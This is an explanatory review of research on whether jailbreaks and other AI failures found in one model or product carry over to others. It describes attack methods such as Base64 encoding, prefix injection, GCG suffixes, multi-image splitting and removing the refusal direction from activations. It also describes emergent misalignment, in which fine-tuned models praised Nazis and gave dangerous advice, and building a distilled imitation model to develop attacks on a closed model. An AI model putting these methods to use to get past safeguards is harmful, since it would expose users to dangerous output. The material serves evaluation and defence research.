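# Whether an AI failure found in one setting predicts failures in others

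## What it means for a failure to carry over

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military war games and reached AI through computer security (CSET, 2025). A red team testing a large language model, an AI that answers text with text, usually starts from a list of things the model must not do and tries one prompt after another until the model does one of them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Some jailbreaks add a few words to a forbidden request, such as an order to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". Others put the request into a code such as Base64, which turns ordinary text into a scrambled-looking string of characters. The usual summary of a red-teaming campaign is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result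 under stated counting rules. A clean result is a test in which no failure appears.

Most people use AI models only through products, such as chatbots and coding assistants. The company that sells the product adds a wrapper to the model, which consists of a system prompt (standing instructions to the model, usually hidden from the user), tools such as web search, filters, and the code that calls the model. In some products, a part of the wrapper called the scaffold splits a task into steps and calls the model for each. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful output or actions. Training builds some of them into the model, and the wrapper adds others. A configuration is one exact combination of model version, wrapper and safeguards, which a red team can test. The deployment context also includes the language, the users and the task.

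Four model versions, ten languages and twenty products make 800 combinations, even without counting differences among users. No red team can test them all, and the versions available early often differ from the released product. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the versions that a company can give outside testers. An early snapshot without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but not how safe the eventual product will be. A pre-release version with safeguards is closer to the product, though it may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that operate after launch. Only the released system represents the product fully, but the public is already using it by the time it can be tested. Products also keep changing after release, so findings can go out of date. Evaluators therefore have to use results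 from a few contexts to infer how the system will behave in many others.

### External validity

Social scientists have long studied this kind of inference as external validity, which is how far a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, a standard textbook on field experiments, point out that most experiments are highly local while their readers want general conclusions. They describe every experiment by four elements, adapted from the psychologist Lee Cronbach: the units that receive a treatment, the treatments, the outcomes observed, and the settings. Any of the four can differ between the study and the case that someone cares about. In their example, a reader has the results of a Memphis study of Head Start, an American preschool programme, and wants to know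 about a similar programme in Dallas, where all four differ. The last column of the table applies the four elements to red teaming.

| Element | What the study covered | What the reader asks about | Counterpart in red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Poor African American children | Poor Hispanic children | The model, in a particular version |
| Treatments | A Head Start programme | A programme whose goals partly overlap | The attack, including the number of tries |
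| Outcomes | Reading scores | Mathematics scores | The harmful result and the rule for counting it |
| Settings | Memphis in the 1980s | Dallas, tomorrow | Language, wrapper, safeguards, users and task |

An inference from Memphis to Dallas is between cases of similar breadth, as is one from an English test to a Swahili one. "We red-teamed the chatbot, so the model is safe" goes from a narrow case to a broad one, so it needs more support.

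Testing a random sample of contexts would give the cleanest support for a claim that a failure carries over. Shadish and colleagues note that researchers hardly ever draw random samples of settings or treatments, often because no complete list exists to draw from, and nobody has such a list for the ways people will use a language model. Shadish and colleagues explain that scientists generalize anyway by judging how similar two cases are, working out which differences matter, extrapolating with care, and explaining what causes the effect. None of this replaces testing in the second context. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments on small models alone cannot establish that their results hold at scale, so someone has to run the larger test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*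 (2026) similarly recommends treating a single trial of AI with human participants as informative about one specific configuration.

### Prompt, attack type and weakness

Transfer means that a failure found in one context also occurs in another. But "failure" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement about whether jailbreaks transfer arises because people don't specify which meaning they intend.

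Defined most narrowly, a failure is an exact prompt. A tester pastes the same words into the second context and looks at the answer. This takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute, but the wording may work only on the first system, especially if software generated it. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack common in this literature, adjusts a string of characters over hundreds of steps until a particular model complies, and the resulting string is often gibberish.

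A type of attack is a method for writing prompts. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E got past its defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", requests for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. Blocking one such request would not have stopped testers from using the same method to write others. To test whether a method transfers to a new context, the tester has to use it to write new prompts for that context.

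A recipe for causing a failure, such as a specific prompt, works because the system has an underlying weakness. Suppose a model's safety training consisted almost entirely of plain text, so the model refuses a request in plain words but answers the same request in Base64. Another model with the same gap may resist the Base64 prompt, perhaps because it decodes Base64 badly, but still answer the request in a different encoding. A prompt's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that the second model lacks the weakness. The same prompt can also succeed in two products because of different weaknesses, such as a gap in training in one and a missing filter in the other, and then fixing the first doesn't show how to fix the second.

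### A worked example

Suppose a red team runs each of 1,000 attack prompts once in context A and once in context B. Of these prompts, 100 succeed in A, 80 succeed in B, and 40 succeed in both.

| | Succeeds in B | Fails in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in A | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Fails in A | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

If success in A had no bearing on success in B, about 8 prompts would work in both, a tenth of the 80 that work in B. The actual number is 40. Of the 100 prompts that work in A, 40% also work in B, compared with 4.4% of the 900 that do not work in A. A prompt that works in A is therefore nine times as likely to work in B as one that does not, so failures found in A are useful information for anyone responsible for B.

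But B has 80 failures, and 40 of them are on prompts where A did not fail. A company that tested only A and fixed every failure it found would leave half of B's failures in place, even if every fix worked perfectly in B.

Predicting a failure in one setting from a failure in another is different from predicting safety from a clean result. The first kind of prediction does well in this example. The second also looks good for a single prompt, because B withstands 95.6% of the prompts that A withstood. But an attacker can try many prompts and needs only one that works, and testing A gave no warning of 40 prompts that work against B. CSET's summary is that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. The value of a clean result depends on how many attempts were made and how rare the failure is.

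The two success rates would be 10% and 8% whether the overlap were zero or 80. Comparing rates therefore doesn't test whether failures transfer, because two contexts can have nearly equal rates and no failures in common.

Part of the drop to 40% in the example may also be due to chance, because language models choose their words partly at random and a prompt that succeeds on one try may fail on the next. If a prompt works half the time in each context and is tried once in each, it will succeed in both only a quarter of the time. Prompts picked because they worked once in A will not all work again even in A, so B's 40% should be compared with how often those prompts succeed again in A. If 60 of the 100 would succeed there a second time, the change of context explains the fall from 60 to 40, and chance explains the fall from 100 to 60.

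### AUROC, a measure of prediction

So far the result in A has been a yes or a no for each prompt. Often an evaluator has a score instead, such as how many of 50 tries produced the failure. The evaluator then sets a threshold and predicts failure in B for every prompt that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises the true positive rate, which is the share of B's real failures that were predicted. It also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of prompts wrongly predicted to fail among those that don't fail in B. Plotting the first rate against the second for every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and AUROC is the area under it.

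AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds in B has a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt that does not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In the worked example, A flags 50% of the prompts that succeed in B and 6.5% of those that do not, for an AUROC of 0.72. Half of all such pairs are ties, which lowers the AUROC. When B predicts A, the AUROC is 0.68.

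*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) computes an AUROC for jailbreak transfer from one model to another in each of the 380 ordered pairs of 20 models, then averages the two directions. The average makes it easier to compare pairs, but it doesn't show which model better predicts the other.

AUROC is useful because it summarizes a score without committing to any threshold, as *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But it is undefined when every item in a dataset belongs to one class, which happened in that paper and would happen here if no prompt succeeded in B. A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold someone has to use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity, reports cases where AUROC is at least 0.85 but the detector catches under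 20% of attacks when the threshold allows 5% false alarms. Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. One detector, set to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of prompts, gave between 11.6% and 27.2% on prompts from real users, depending on the model.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common failures are. If A's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same but only 8 prompts in 1,000 succeed in B, AUROC is still 0.72, while the chance that a prompt flagged by A succeeds in B drops from 40% to about 6%.

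### When two success rates are comparable

Evaluators often compare attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard helped. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, argues that the rates often cannot support such conclusions. It treats a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack reaches its goal, given a definition of success, a population of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. On this view, two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity).

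Their main case is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and 0.31 for the other attack, GCG. They generated only one response per harmful request for GCG. For their own method, they generated 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, used a scoring model to choose the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if that response passed. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

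Chouldechova and colleagues then ran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, holding the counting rule constant. One-attempt success stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, and large gains appeared only when they counted the best of many attempts. They also sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a high-randomness setting, to each of 160 requests from another study, without adding a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Repeated sampling alone therefore came close to the best of the 17 jailbreaks in that other study, which scored 0.88 on the same model, although that study used a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

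The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether a response counts as harmful, can make two systems appear to fail at different rates when they don't. Suppose that two systems each fail half the time, and that the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. For the first system, it catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe answers. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured failure rates are then 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar effect in practice. Under a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order.

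*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by giving identical outputs to eight automated judges. The outputs were 1,040 responses to GCG attacks, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, and the measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A human annotator found hardly any difference between the models. The paper also tested a much stronger attack, which edits the model's internals to remove its tendency to refuse, and all eight judges gave it a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG's. Changing the judge may therefore alter which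 of two success rates is higher when they differ by about three points, but not when the gap is this large.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the requirements to comparisons of how common a failure is, such as "the failure is half as common in B", but not to red teaming that seeks only to show that a failure can happen. Reproducing a jailbreak in context B shows that the failure can happen there, however often it does.

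To show that a failure carries over, an evaluator has to keep much of the test the same while the context changes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that a measured harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for provoking harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and for what) and the sampling. A change in any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. The evaluator therefore needs the same harmful goals, the same number of attempts per goal, the same rule for combining attempts, and the same randomness settings unless those are under study. Using the same judge is not enough, because its error rates also have to be similar in both contexts, which the evaluator can check by reviewing a sample of its verdicts by hand in each. The testers' instructions should also stay the same, since *On the Framing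 Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that changing only the instructions in automated red teaming changed both the attacks and the harms found. The evaluator then changes one part of the context at a time, because if the language and the safeguards change together, nobody can tell which of them affected the rate.

Evaluators need separate tests to learn whether A's failures carry over to B and how weak B is. Rerunning the prompts that succeeded in A shows whether those particular failures carry over, but it makes B look less vulnerable than it is, because the testers selected the prompts for working in A. Giving a red team the same hours and tools used on A to attack B afresh shows how weak B is, but gives little evidence of whether A's failures predicted that weakness.

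## Causes that produce the same failure in many contexts

A failure occurs in the contexts that share its cause. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions because of one line in its system prompt, the failure is probably limited to that product. Other companies' chatbots probably share the failure if it comes from a training method that nearly every developer uses. An evaluator who knows the cause can therefore predict whether the failure will occur in contexts that nobody has tested.

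### Conflicting goals and uneven coverage

In pretraining, a chatbot learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In later stages, developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two faults in this process.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes two faults that make jailbreaks possible. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's goals conflict. For example, an attacker may tell the model to open its answer with cheerful agreement. Instruction training favours obeying because the order looks harmless, and pretraining favours carrying on because text that opens with agreement rarely turns into a refusal. The second fault is mismatched generalization, which arises because pretraining covers far more ground than safety training.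 Base64 jailbreaks probably exploit this gap, because large models learn the encoding in pretraining.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time, using 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. Two of the tests were controls that changed a single element of an attack. Telling GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase worked on 22% of requests, compared with 6% when the phrase was a plain greeting. Telling it not to use common phrases of refusal worked on 25%, but reversing those instructions worked on none. The second control is better evidence because the first drop is only from seven successes to two.

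Training can block one method of attack without removing the underlying cause, as the results for Claude show. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other method succeeded against Claude.

Uneven coverage also explains why some models resist an attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave a harmful answer to only 3% of the Base64 requests, but 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. A more capable successor can therefore have a vulnerability that tests of the older model would have missed. Wei and colleagues could confirm their two explanations only indirectly, because the companies kept their training data secret.

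More recent data suggest that many attacks bypass refusal whatever the topic. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares plain harmful requests with disguised versions of them in eleven hazard categories. For plain requests, the rate of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. For disguised requests, the range narrowed to 14.78% to 22.66%. Training had made models much safer on some topics than on others, and the disguises removed most of that difference.

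### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer of its network turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space may correspond to a concept. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

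For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. Doing this at each layer, and at several positions near the end of the prompt, gave many candidate directions. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. To remove a direction r (scaled to length 1) from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

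x′ = x − (x · r) r

After researchers removed the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga.

If a model's refusals to help with a bomb and to write a defamatory article depend on the same direction, an attack that suppresses that direction should work for both. The finding therefore predicts transfer between harmful topics within a model. It is weaker evidence about transfer between models, because Arditi and colleagues had to compute a separate direction for each model. Transfer between models depends partly on how similar their internal representations are.

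Even after the removal, the system prompt strongly affected how often one model complied with harmful requests, though it made little difference in another. The researchers also made the removal permanent by editing the models' weights, and tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of them with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%.

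Later work only partly supports the idea of a single direction. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests with missing information. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), but adding any of them increased refusal in much the same way. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were unanswerable for other reasons.

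Recognizing harm also seems to be separate from refusing. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. Models may also differ in what triggers refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), refusal tracked harm in two of the four models and broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. An attack that hides the harm in a request might therefore work on some models but not on others that refuse equally often.

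Researchers disagree about whether different jailbreaks exploit the same mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that several types of jailbreak shift a model's activations in similar directions, and that countering the shift from one type also made others less successful. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) studied 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a prompt would succeed. On methods included in training, the classifiers were right at least 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often below 50%. Prediction carried over better only in a Mistral model with little safety training.

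Both results could hold if different attacks affect the same refusal mechanism in different ways. In that case, a defender who finds one successful attack has good reason to think others exist, but doesn't learn from it what they look like.

### The same request in a different form

If safety training covers some forms of a request better than others, changing only the form should change whether a model refuses. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) tested this with matched sets of requests in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. Their standard for a safe model is that a safe response to one version of a request guarantees a safe response to every other version with the same meaning.

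One set had 4,136 harmful instructions, each in six versions. The versions gave the instruction in one message or spread it over several, and asked for the answer in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil. The other set had 500 instructions in 13 versions, including plain text, text in one image and text split across several images. The researchers tested eight models on the first set and six on the second.

Averaged over models, attacks in a single message succeeded 21.0% of the time and attacks spread over several messages succeeded 24.1% of the time. These averages are close, but the results differed on individual requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% worked only in a single message. If the two forms were equally effective, chance would still make some attacks work in only one form, but there would be about as many of each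 kind.

Images made more difference, with average success rates of 16.4% for one image and 28.4% for several. The most dangerous form depended on the model:

| Model | Plain text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |

Uneven coverage gives an evaluator reason to expect that a model with a good record on plain text will fail in some other form, but that form can differ between models. A test of Claude would have pointed to the wrong form for Gemini.

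Broomfield and colleagues also built a filter to reverse the change of form. It has a model rewrite each incoming request in plain English, then checks whether the model refuses the rewritten version. On the two image attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o, the filter cut the success rate from 44% to 6%. NeMo Guardrails, an existing filter from Nvidia, did about as well at 7%, but 42% of harmless requests were refused with it, compared with 17% with the new filter and 13% with no filter. GPT-4o refused most of the harmful requests once they were in plain English, so its safety training did cover their content, but their original form had kept that training from taking effect.

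### Emergent misalignment

A fault can also spread from one subject to others during training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, and in Nature in 2026, and called it emergent misalignment.

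*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Other narrow faults have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers to questions outside their training subject 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

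One interpretation is that training on bad examples changes the assistant's general character, which then affects its behavior on any subject. Dubiński and colleagues propose that the model also learns to misbehave specifically when a prompt resembles those examples. Common remedies may suppress the general tendency to misbehave but leave the misbehavior that such prompts trigger.

They tested this by applying such remedies and then asking questions with and without a cue from the training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the same pattern when the training data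 contained only harmful examples, all of which asked for a particular answer format.

| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipes, with 20% poisonous fish recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
| Ordinary chats, with 20% insecure code (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to look like Python code |
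| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | 0.41% with the same format |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentioned a class |
| Harmful medical advice in a special format (*Semantic Containment*) | 0.0% to 1.0% | 12.2% to 22.8% when the question asked for that format |

The third row shows that later training on good chats can remove most of the problem, even when the cue is present. The result in the fourth row did not carry over to GPT-4o, a closely related model, which gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the teaching cue after training on the same data.

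The cues that trigger a failure can be hard to guess. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, in the hope that the behaviour will disappear when the instruction is removed. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on data that teaches GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona. The persona mostly disappeared, but it returned nearly every time they restored the instruction, and often when they gave an instruction with the opposite meaning. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Under one loosely related instruction, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity between prompts' internal activations is a better predictor of which prompts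 bring misalignment back than similarity in wording.

Good behaviour on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a model will behave well in contexts that resemble its bad training data. When a cue from that data is present, the misbehaviour covers many subjects. Misalignment can also persist in tasks where the model acts as an agent after it has disappeared from chat tests.

### Local causes

Other failures come from something that few contexts share. On 7 July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, accidentally added a set of outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the Grok team said it had removed parts of the instructions in a series of experiments and traced the behaviour to three lines,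 one of which told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people.

Even those lines were harmful only in combination with a particular model. When Dubiński and colleagues used nearly the same wording as a system prompt, it produced a great deal of misalignment in versions of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, but none in ordinary GPT-4.1. A developer who found such a line in another product would have reason to test it, but could not assume that it caused harm there.

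Gaps and accidental patterns in training data can cause failures that are just as local. A model may refuse a request in English and answer it in a language that its safety training barely covered. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several odd behaviours of Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, to particular parts of that data. Tülu 3 sometimes denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 questions of the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", which taught it to reject not only false premises but also true ones phrased the same way. The error became less common when the researchers trained new versions with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true premises.

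A missing filter is a third kind of local cause. In Broomfield and colleagues' filter test, GPT-4o itself never changed. Its vulnerability to the image attacks would therefore be present in every product built on it, but only products without a suitable filter would expose that vulnerability to users.

### Changing one feature at a time

To find out which kind of cause produced a failure, an evaluator can change one feature of the failing case and hold the rest constant. Suppose a shop's chatbot, which runs on another company's model, answers a dangerous request written in an encoding. The evaluator runs each version of the case 50 times.

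| Version | Harmful answers in 50 tries | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | The failure is repeatable |
| Another dangerous request, same encoding | 27 | The topic matters little |
| Same request in plain English | 0 | The encoding is necessary |
| System prompt removed | 31 | The shop's instructions are not the cause |
| Output filter added | 3 | A filter would block most of these answers |

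The differences between 27, 30 and 31 could easily be due to chance. The pattern suggests that the model's safety training has a gap, and the shop has no filter to catch the resulting failures. The evaluator should expect the same failure on other dangerous topics and in other unfiltered products that use this model, and should test other encodings next. If removing the system prompt had stopped the failure, the evaluator would instead look for the line in the prompt that caused it and check the products that share that line.

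Slightly rewording a prompt is a useful early test of whether a failure reflects a broader weakness or only that prompt's wording. Murray and colleagues reworded each failing prompt in 20 ways without changing its substance, and sampled 100 responses to each version. Failure rates fell only slightly, so the failures did not depend on the exact words.

A harmless request in the same form is an important control. If the chatbot can't answer an encoded question about cooking, its failure to answer an encoded question about poison isn't evidence of safety. According to the MLCommons benchmark, an encoded attack can score low because the model couldn't decode the request, because the judge couldn't decode the answer, or because the model detected the attack. Even with this control, refusal rates aren't enough to distinguish some causes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) says that an encoding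 might prevent a model from recognizing harm, or the model might still recognize harm without this leading it to refuse. More safety data would help with the first problem, but the second calls for repairing the link between recognition and refusal.

Causes can also combine. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, encoding both the request and the answer in Base64 succeeded on 34% of requests, but encoding only the request succeeded on 9% and only the answer on 6%. Undoing either change removes most of the effect, so an evaluator who undoes only one could wrongly conclude that it is the sole cause. When two causes are each sufficient, removing one changes nothing, so an evaluator could overlook it. An evaluator can catch both mistakes by also adding the suspected causes, separately and together, to a case where the model behaves correctly and checking whether it then fails.

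Shared failures may also depend more on the request than on the attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined why different defences around one model tend to fail on the same requests. It found that 71% of the association came from how easily the undefended model produced each harmful behaviour, although the original hypothesis was that the shared model's shallow safety training would explain it. An evaluator should therefore measure how often each request succeeds without any attack before concluding that the attack exploits a common cause.

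All of these tests start from a known failure, but a conditionally misaligned model may not show one without the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know what bad data a model was trained on is unlikely to guess the cue. A developer with access to the data can search it for possible cues, but an outside red team usually has only the model's behaviour to go on.

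## From one model or version to another

When someone jailbreaks a chatbot, its developer wants to know whether the next version will have the same weakness, and other developers want to know whether their own models have it. Researchers study this by taking attacks that work on one model (the source) and trying them on another (the target). Published results range from almost no transfer to almost complete transfer. Much of the variation comes from how strong the attack is and how similar the two models are.

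### Strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for features that predict when a jailbreak will transfer. Their paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, is an earlier version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They studied 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. The models range from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods from a published benchmark to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt 10 times, for about 2 million responses.

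A judge built on GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0, for a safe or irrelevant answer, to 1, for full help with the harmful request. The researchers combined a prompt's ten scores, s₁ to s₁₀, in two ways:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

If a model refuses nine times and gives full help once, the jailbreak has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. The distinction matters because the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1 for nearly one prompt in five. A tester who sampled only one response to such a prompt could have missed the jailbreak.

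To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both of them 10,000 harmless instructions. Using harmless text kept refusal training from affecting the result. They recorded each model's activations at the end of each instruction, about 80% of the way through the network's layers, and listed the 100 other instructions with the closest activations. If G_A is the set of all these neighbour pairs in model A and G_B is the set in model B, then

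similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

The similarity between two models is the number of pairs found in both sets divided by the number found in at least one. A similarity of 0.5 means that the models agree, on average, on about 67 of an instruction's 100 neighbours, compared with about one by chance. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, the researchers used a prompt's strength on the source model to predict whether its success on the target model would reach 0.5. They scored these predictions by AUROC and averaged the scores for both directions between each two models. Highly similar models never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar models showed strong transfer. An evaluator who finds a strong jailbreak in one model should therefore expect it to work on a very similar one, but can't assume that a dissimilar model is safe from it.

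Only 190 of the 380 pairs are distinct, because both measures are the same in either direction. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama 70B. A high AUROC doesn't prove that two models share a particular weakness, because some requests succeed easily against almost any model. But such requests would not alone explain why prediction improves when the models are more similar.

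### Making one model resemble another

Similar models often share training data and methods, which could cause both the similarity and the transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions and received no harmful requests, and the student learned to reproduce the answers. To preserve the student's safeguards, the researchers also trained it on 5,120 of its own refusals.

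They did this with three pairs of models, each pair drawn from two families. When Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded more often on the teacher, at every threshold for "strong" that the researchers tried, from 0.5 to 0.9. This held for both the original prompts and new suffixes that the researchers optimized on the student.

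The experiment is better evidence of causation than the correlation is, but it covers only three pairs, each trained once with the same settings. Transfer also didn't closely follow similarity as training went on. The extra refusals may instead explain the result by making the student harder to jailbreak, so that only unusually powerful attacks still counted as strong. Training a student on the same refusals without the teacher's answers would distinguish the two explanations.

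If jailbreaks transfer because models are similar, an attacker can train a model to imitate a closed model's harmless answers, develop jailbreaks on the imitation, and send the closed model a harmful request only when the attack is ready. The developer would have no earlier harmful requests to detect. A model trained on another company's outputs might also share some of that company's failures, even if the two companies' safety training has nothing in common.

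Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in what safety training covers, but their results fit both explanations. Two models that represent text similarly may also generalize from safety training in similar ways, which would leave them with the same gaps.

### Attacks that failed to transfer

The 2023 paper that introduced GCG described its optimized suffixes as universal and transferable. Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed this in their 2024 paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Angell and colleagues note that transfer has been especially unreliable when the target model was trained to produce the answers people prefer.

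These suffixes can be specific to the models they were optimized on. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested suffixes optimized jointly on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. They succeeded 40.2% of the time against models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B, but 0.6% of the time against models fine-tuned from the larger Llama 2 13B. Another attack in the study, developed on Llama 2 13B itself, succeeded 62.6% of the time against the models fine-tuned from it, so those models were not robust.

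*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer. One concerns the model's internal response to the request without a suffix. Whether a suffix transfers therefore depends partly on the request, so testing only a few requests could be misleading.

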